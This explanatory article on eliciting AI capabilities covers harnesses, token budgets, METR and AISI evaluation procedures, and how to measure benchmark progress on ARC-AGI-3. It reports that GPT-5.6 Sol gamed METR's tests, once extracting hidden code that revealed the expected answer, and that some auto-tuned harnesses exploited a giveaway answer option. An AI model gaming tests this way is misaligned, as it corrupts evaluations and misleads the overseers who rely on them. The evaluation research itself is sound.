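In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied harnesses using results from 18 models on a public leaderboard. In the strongest cases, a different harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. This is a saving in running costs, so it isn't comparable with a gain in training compute. The saving was measured against a general-purpose harness in which the model has to write Python code for every action, and it would have been smaller against a better one.

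On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, switching to a specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. So an estimate of one model's overhang may be wrong for another model, even on the same benchmark.

### How evaluators look for hidden skill

Safety evaluators can't wait for a reliable multiplier, because they have to judge what a model might do after its release. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a procedure for this. Evaluators improve their set-up on one group of tasks, the development set, and then measure the model on a separate test set. They treat each failure according to its cause:

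- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The harness may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused to answer. Evaluators correct these even during the final test.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to fix them on the development set but let them stand in the final test.
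- **Trade-offs** have a fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either correct these throughout or treat those that remain after development as real.

They can stop once they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing. METR described these rules as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar current practice, in which staff choose a harness on a development set, run the model six times on each test task, then check for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens.

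*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* outlines the checklist that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and keep trying prompting techniques until they run out of promising ones. They also record what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses its tools and can pursue a goal by itself. Fine-tuning can also check the results of prompting, because it sometimes recovers a skill that prompts miss, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Outside evaluators can usually fine-tune a commercial model only if the company offers this as a service, and then only with the methods it allows.

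Evaluators can also raise the token budget until the score levels off, though some scores are still rising at the largest budget tested. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In its tests of narrow security skills, models solved about 8% of tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million. In its simulated attacks on computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models benefit more from large budgets, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A budget that was large enough for an older model may therefore hide much of what a newer one can do.

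### Safety margins

Even a careful search will miss something, so evaluators can add a safety margin by acting before the measured score reaches the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a danger threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded 12% of the time on every task would pass them all and meet the threshold, even though its average success rate was only 12%.

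METR wants evaluators to state that their margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it that much, and somebody later compares the model's actual performance with the forecast. This is a good rule because it makes the margin a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. There is still little evidence for how large the margin should be.

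### Public contests

A contest is a cheap way to get several independent teams to try to draw out a model's capabilities. In March 2025 the research group Palisade added AI entries to two "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams exploit security flaws to find hidden text. Petrov and Volkov report that the prize money was $7,500.

In the first competition, the best AI agent finished 20th among 403 registered teams. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. One of those four came from a team that spent about 500 hours on its harness, another from a person who spent 17 hours, and a third was Anthropic's ready-made Claude Code with a suitable prompt. The challenges were too easy to show whether extra work on a harness makes a difference.

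The second competition was harder, and the results varied much more. The 500-hour harness solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th among 8,129 teams. Palisade's own three agents solved five, three and two, because their harness was not designed to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have seen at most a quarter of what AI could do there.

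Contests find only what their entrants look for, though. Palisade invited nine security start-ups to the first competition, and none accepted.

### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that later did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, and tried to measure its 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled professional. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating success to length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

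Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
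| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The middle estimate is nearly two working weeks, but its interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

None of the three ways to score attempts in which Sol cheated is satisfactory, because cheating doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting such an attempt as a failure may underrate the model, and counting it as a success may overrate it. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

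Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Having so few long tasks makes the estimate unstable, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and the tester fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, as METR does, to success rate against the logarithm of task length. If the model succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 28 hours. With 70% it crosses at about 141 hours, and with 75% at about 3,200 hours. When only five tasks are that long, the result on a single task can change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

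METR therefore doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. AISI has a similar problem with its security tests, whose longest task takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks, so the upper limits of AISI's estimates for them are very uncertain.

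The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours describes uncertainty about how well Sol performed in METR's set-up, not the size of Sol's capability overhang. Longer tasks and less cheating would narrow the interval, but a better harness could still raise the whole estimate.

### Evidence of small and large overhangs

If little of a model's capability is still hidden, independent teams should reach similar scores on tasks they haven't used for tuning. Fine-tuning and larger token budgets should add little to the best prompt's score, and so should retesting the model a year later with new methods.

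METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 software and general computer tasks. The base model succeeded on 5%, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Most of the improvement evidently came from OpenAI's post-training, though the 5% may be too low because METR spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model.

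METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether popular commercial harnesses do better than METR's own. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple harness in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, but they compared it with different harnesses than METR did.

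The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest the opposite. Within about a month of METR's review, two general settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, and the Schema harness later raised it from 13.3% to 96.7%. In AISI's security tests, a bigger budget alone also produced large gains.

The overhang on software tasks may be small because companies have already put a great deal of work into eliciting programming skill, which they sell. METR raised this possibility in 2024, warning that dangerous abilities might be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for and so have more room for easy gains. A small overhang on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has little hidden capability in other areas.

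## Using crossing dates to measure the speed of progress

Crossing dates change when models improve or when people find better ways to run them. On METR's software tasks, extra elicitation has recently added little, so the measured speed mostly reflects new models. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's public score without changing its parameters, so the measured speed there depends heavily on how testers ran each model.

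### Splitting a gain between model and elicitation

Let *S*(*M*, *E*) be the score of model *M* with elicitation *E*, which covers the prompt, harness, reasoning effort and sampling budget. Suppose an old model with an old harness scores 20%, and a year later a new model with a new harness scores 70%. Splitting the 50-point gain takes two more tests:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
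| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

If the harness changes first, elicitation adds 10 points and the new model adds 40. If the model changes first, it adds 20 points and elicitation adds 30. The answers differ because the new model makes better use of the new harness. One solution is to average them, writing 0 for old and 1 for new:

elicitation's part = ½[*S*(*M*₀, *E*₁) − *S*(*M*₀, *E*₀)] + ½[*S*(*M*₁, *E*₁) − *S*(*M*₁, *E*₀)]

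Averaging attributes 20 points of the gain to elicitation and 30 to the model. This split is only a convention, because 20 of the 50 points appear only when the new model and the new harness are used together. A report should therefore also give the range for elicitation's share, which here is 20% to 60% of the gain.

For larger comparisons, *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every model in every harness and splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. Its "harness share" is the sum of the harness and interaction parts divided by the total variation. In the example above, it is 36%.

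Published comparisons disagree about whether the model or the harness affects scores more. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that one model's scores typically spanned 15.6 points across harnesses, while scores in one harness spanned 12.0 points across models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, found that the range across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses. The choice of models and harnesses may explain much of the disagreement, since adding one very weak model widens the range across models.

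Neither figure measures how much of the progress over time came from harnesses. Harnesses could make a large difference at any given time and still add nothing to the trend if they never improved.

### How discovery lags distort a duration

The time AI takes to cross the human range runs from its first crossing of a low baseline to its first crossing of a high one. Suppose the first model capable of beginner level comes out in January 2020 and the first capable of expert level in January 2024. A one-year discovery lag can have these effects:

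| Lag | Beginner level demonstrated | Expert level demonstrated | Measured duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2020 | January 2024 | 4 years |
| At the lower end | January 2021 | January 2024 | 3 years |
| At the upper end | January 2020 | January 2025 | 5 years |
| At both ends | January 2021 | January 2025 | 4 years |

The measured duration is the time between the two model releases, plus the upper lag, minus the lower lag. If the lags are equal, the duration is right even though both dates are late.

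A lag can delay a crossing only until a newer model passes the baseline without any special method, so the error is rarely longer than the wait for that model. This error is negligible compared with the 30 years AI took at Go, but for language models it can be most of the duration.

On the medical licensing questions, for example, the time from the pass mark of about 60% to the 87% human figure ranges from three to about 21 months, depending on what counts as the second crossing. Google's Flan-PaLM clearly beat the pass mark in December 2022, and GPT-4 with Medprompt passed the human figure 11 months later, in November 2023. If the first GPT-4 could already have done this when OpenAI released it in March 2023, the gap is three months. If only a plain prompt counts, the gap is about 21 months, ending with o1-preview in September 2024.

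### The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026

The table covers five models on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (2026) give the scores for GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models. The figures for Sol come from OpenAI, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize. "Context settings" are the company's features for keeping a model's reasoning and summarising long conversations.

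| Model | Result published, 2026 | Official harness, semi-private games | Official harness, public games | With the company's context settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 May | 0.43% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 June | 1.5% | 4.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By late July | 7.8% | 13.3% | 38.3% (public) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October | 62.7% | – | 98.6% (semi-private) |

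The official series measures how well a model plays when only its visible text carries over from move to move. The series with context settings measures how well a customer can get the model to play by using the company's memory features. This second series has only two points, from different sets of games, so it can't give a precise speed of progress. Astra's best score with these settings was 99.9%, but the table uses 98.6% because that run had the same maximum reasoning effort as the run that scored 62.7%.

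In the official series, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months, but the official method changed during that time.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new scoring rules and new versions of 15 games to 14 April. GPT-5.5's score appeared after that, so the change probably affects only comparisons with scores from the benchmark's launch in March.

A change to the prompt matters more. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only a move, such as "ACTION1", which left them without notes for later turns. On 1 June ARC Prize announced a new prompt that told models their text would carry forward. It did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5's 0.43% comes from the old prompt and Sol's 7.8% from the new one, so the 18-fold rise combines the effects of a better model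 and a better prompt.

Some evidence suggests that such a prompt can matter. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, built short artificial tasks in which the harness dropped a fact that the model needed later. Inviting gpt-6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, to carry information forward raised its success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. This doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 would have gained on the games. A rerun would show that, and it would cost about $6,700 at the average cost of the six models. ARC Prize's 12 semi-private runs of Astra cost about $358,500 at list prices.

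Spending and reasoning effort varied too. ARC Prize's policy caps official runs at $10,000, but the Astra run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. Opus 5 ran only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at that setting, although "high" may mean different things at different companies.

Random variation between runs is a smaller problem. Each official score comes from a single run. Lencevicius got 58 and 18 points from two runs of the same model and harness on one game, which suggests a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. If all 55 semi-private games varied that much independently, the overall score would have a standard error of about 4 points, far less than the rises from Sol to Opus 5 and from Opus 5 to Astra.

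New models therefore probably account for most of the official rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Some of their gain may be specific to this kind of game. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's jump, that targeted training was a plausible factor and that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

### The elicitation share from Sol to Astra

The semi-private score rose by 90.8 points from Sol on the official harness to Astra with context settings. If the model changes first, the settings add 35.9 of those points, or 40%.

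The other order requires Sol's semi-private score with the settings, but OpenAI tested them on the public games, where Sol scored 38.3%. If the semi-private score were the same, the settings would add 30.5 points, a 34% share. Their share would be 13% if the score were 20%, and 46% if it were 50%. The public score may be too high an estimate, since Sol and Opus 4.8 both scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones with the official harness.

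The settings' share of the gain also depends on the scale, because a point near the top of a test can be harder to earn than one in the middle. An alternative scale is log-odds, the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*) for a score *s*. On that scale, with 38.3% as the substitute, the settings account for 56% of the gain if the model changes first and 30% if the settings change first. Elicitation evidently contributed a substantial share, but an exact percentage would be misleading.

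The two setups differ even more in how long AI took to cross the human range. With context settings, Astra is the first model in the table to pass the average tester's estimated 48%, and it passed the much stricter official baseline at the same time, so the measured time between the two crossings is zero. On the official harness, Astra passed only the average tester's score, so AI had not yet crossed the full range.

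### A fixed harness or the best available one

A rise in scores is easier to attribute to the model when every test in a series uses the same harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends a locked harness for comparing models, and gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another on the same benchmark. A chart that switched between these harnesses could show the score doubling or halving without any change in the model.

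But a harness can hold back a model that would otherwise do well. In the artificial tasks, gpt-6-luna succeeded every time when it could again look up a fact that had dropped out of its context window. When it couldn't, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Better reasoning can't recover a lost fact unless the model wrote it down earlier. The problem may grow as models become capable of longer tasks, because more of their earlier work falls outside the context window.

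Lencevicius also changed ARC-AGI-3's harness one part at a time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On four public games, the model averaged 9.2% with the official method and 63.1% when the harness summarised old moves instead of dropping them. Removing the invitation to write notes lowered this to 36.3%, and sending the model's private reasoning back to it raised the score to 71.8%. Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap and counted only one run of each version, so estimates of each change's share of the gain are unreliable. In one game, counting an earlier run instead would cut private reasoning's share of the total gain from 57% to 35%.

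*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on customer-service tasks and found that even their apparent ranking changed with the harness. The test used only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so some of those changes may be luck.

Using the best available harness avoids much of the understatement, but it credits models with other people's engineering. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 on the 25 public games, while the model's official score on the semi-private games is 30.16%. The harness logged every board and let Opus 5 write and run code, and Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts. The post describes the harness as an ordinary production one, but the published code borrows tools from PRO-LONG, which researchers had used for these games.

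*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, with a rise from 30% to 95.5%. Karten and colleagues caution that their reference scores came from outside their own tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. These results also leave almost no room to measure later progress. If Opus 5 can score 99.95% on the public games, Astra can improve on it by at most 0.05 percentage points.

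Some improvements to a harness don't carry over to new tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied systems that automatically improve harnesses, and found that much of the gain often came from overfitting or from extra computation at test time. Some harnesses ended up exploiting a giveaway answer option, and one included an instruction to choose it without solving the problem. In one comparison of 16 model-benchmark pairs, scores on new tasks rose in 10 and fell in 6.

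METR lets the harness vary between models but chooses it by much the same rule each time, and it plots each model's time horizon against the model's release date. One of METR's default harnesses alternates between actions and their results, and another adds an adviser before each action. These simple harnesses still did well when METR compared them with Claude Code and Codex.

This is a good compromise for a long series, though the dates remain uncertain. METR (2026) puts the historical error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. If time horizons double every six months, an error of that size would shift a crossing date by six months either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results are correlated.

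Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training can match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. This helps explain how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though its training run was probably smaller. The estimate covers changes to the model's training, so it can't be used to adjust a trend for the effect of harnesses that people build later.

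### Whether elicitation belongs in the measure

Jumps in elicitation may make crossing speed a poor measure of underlying progress when crossings take months. On ARC-AGI-3 and the medical questions, a single method could change the measured duration severalfold. This objection is much weaker when crossings take decades, and jumps in elicitation don't explain the official rise from Sol to Astra. "Underlying" also needs a definition. If it means training compute, GPT-5 was probably a step backwards from GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many tasks.

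Others count elicitation as part of progress because new methods keep appearing. Since 2022, chain of thought, Medprompt, reasoning training and refinement loops have each raised scores. Models are also getting better at doing elicitation themselves. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested how well successive models could improve a harness, and the last model did better than the first in all six series of releases, which spanned eight months.

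The gains vary widely, however. In the same study, the average gain on GAIA was 0.310 when the model started with an empty harness and 0.023 when it started with a good one. METR's elicitation work on GPT-4 added eight points, while the Schema harness added 83 points to Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Discovery lags have ranged from days to possibly many months. Elicitation has produced gains regularly enough for a forecaster to expect more, but they are too uneven to treat as a constant monthly contribution.

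Series with a fixed method are the better guide to how quickly models are improving, because even one new instruction can spoil a comparison, as the GPT-5.5 case shows. But they are not enough to forecast when AI will be able to do a job, which also depends on what people can get from it with good tools. Opus 5's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 30%, while the same model in a harness could finish every public game.

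Forecasts therefore need both a series with a fixed harness and one with the best available harness. The fixed series should be the main evidence of how fast models are improving, and the other should set the date when people could first use the capability. A large gap between the two means that people could gain a lot from better harnesses before the next model arrives.

### How to report a speed

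1. **Hold the method fixed.** Keep the same prompt, harness, reasoning effort, spending limit and test questions, and start a new series when one of them changes. For ARC-AGI-3, the official comparison should start with models tested on the June prompt, which leaves out GPT-5.5.

2. **Rerun old models where possible.** Two runs would help most here: GPT-5.5 with the June prompt, and Sol with its context settings on the semi-private games. The first would show how much the prompt contributed to the early rise. The second would supply the missing score in the split between Sol and Astra. If a company has withdrawn an old model, the report should leave its score blank instead of borrowing one from another set of questions.

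3. **Report an interval.** If the lower crossing happened between dates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the upper one between *b*₁ and *b*₂, the duration lies between *b*₁ − *a*₂ and *b*₂ − *a*₁. For the medical questions, with the lower crossing in December 2022 and the upper one between March and November 2023, that gives 3 to 11 months. The three-month end holds only if the first GPT-4 could have passed with Medprompt.

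4. **State the share due to elicitation.** Give the result for both orders and name the scale. From Sol to Astra, context settings contributed 34% to 40% of the gain in points, provided that Sol's public score is a fair substitute for the missing semi-private one.
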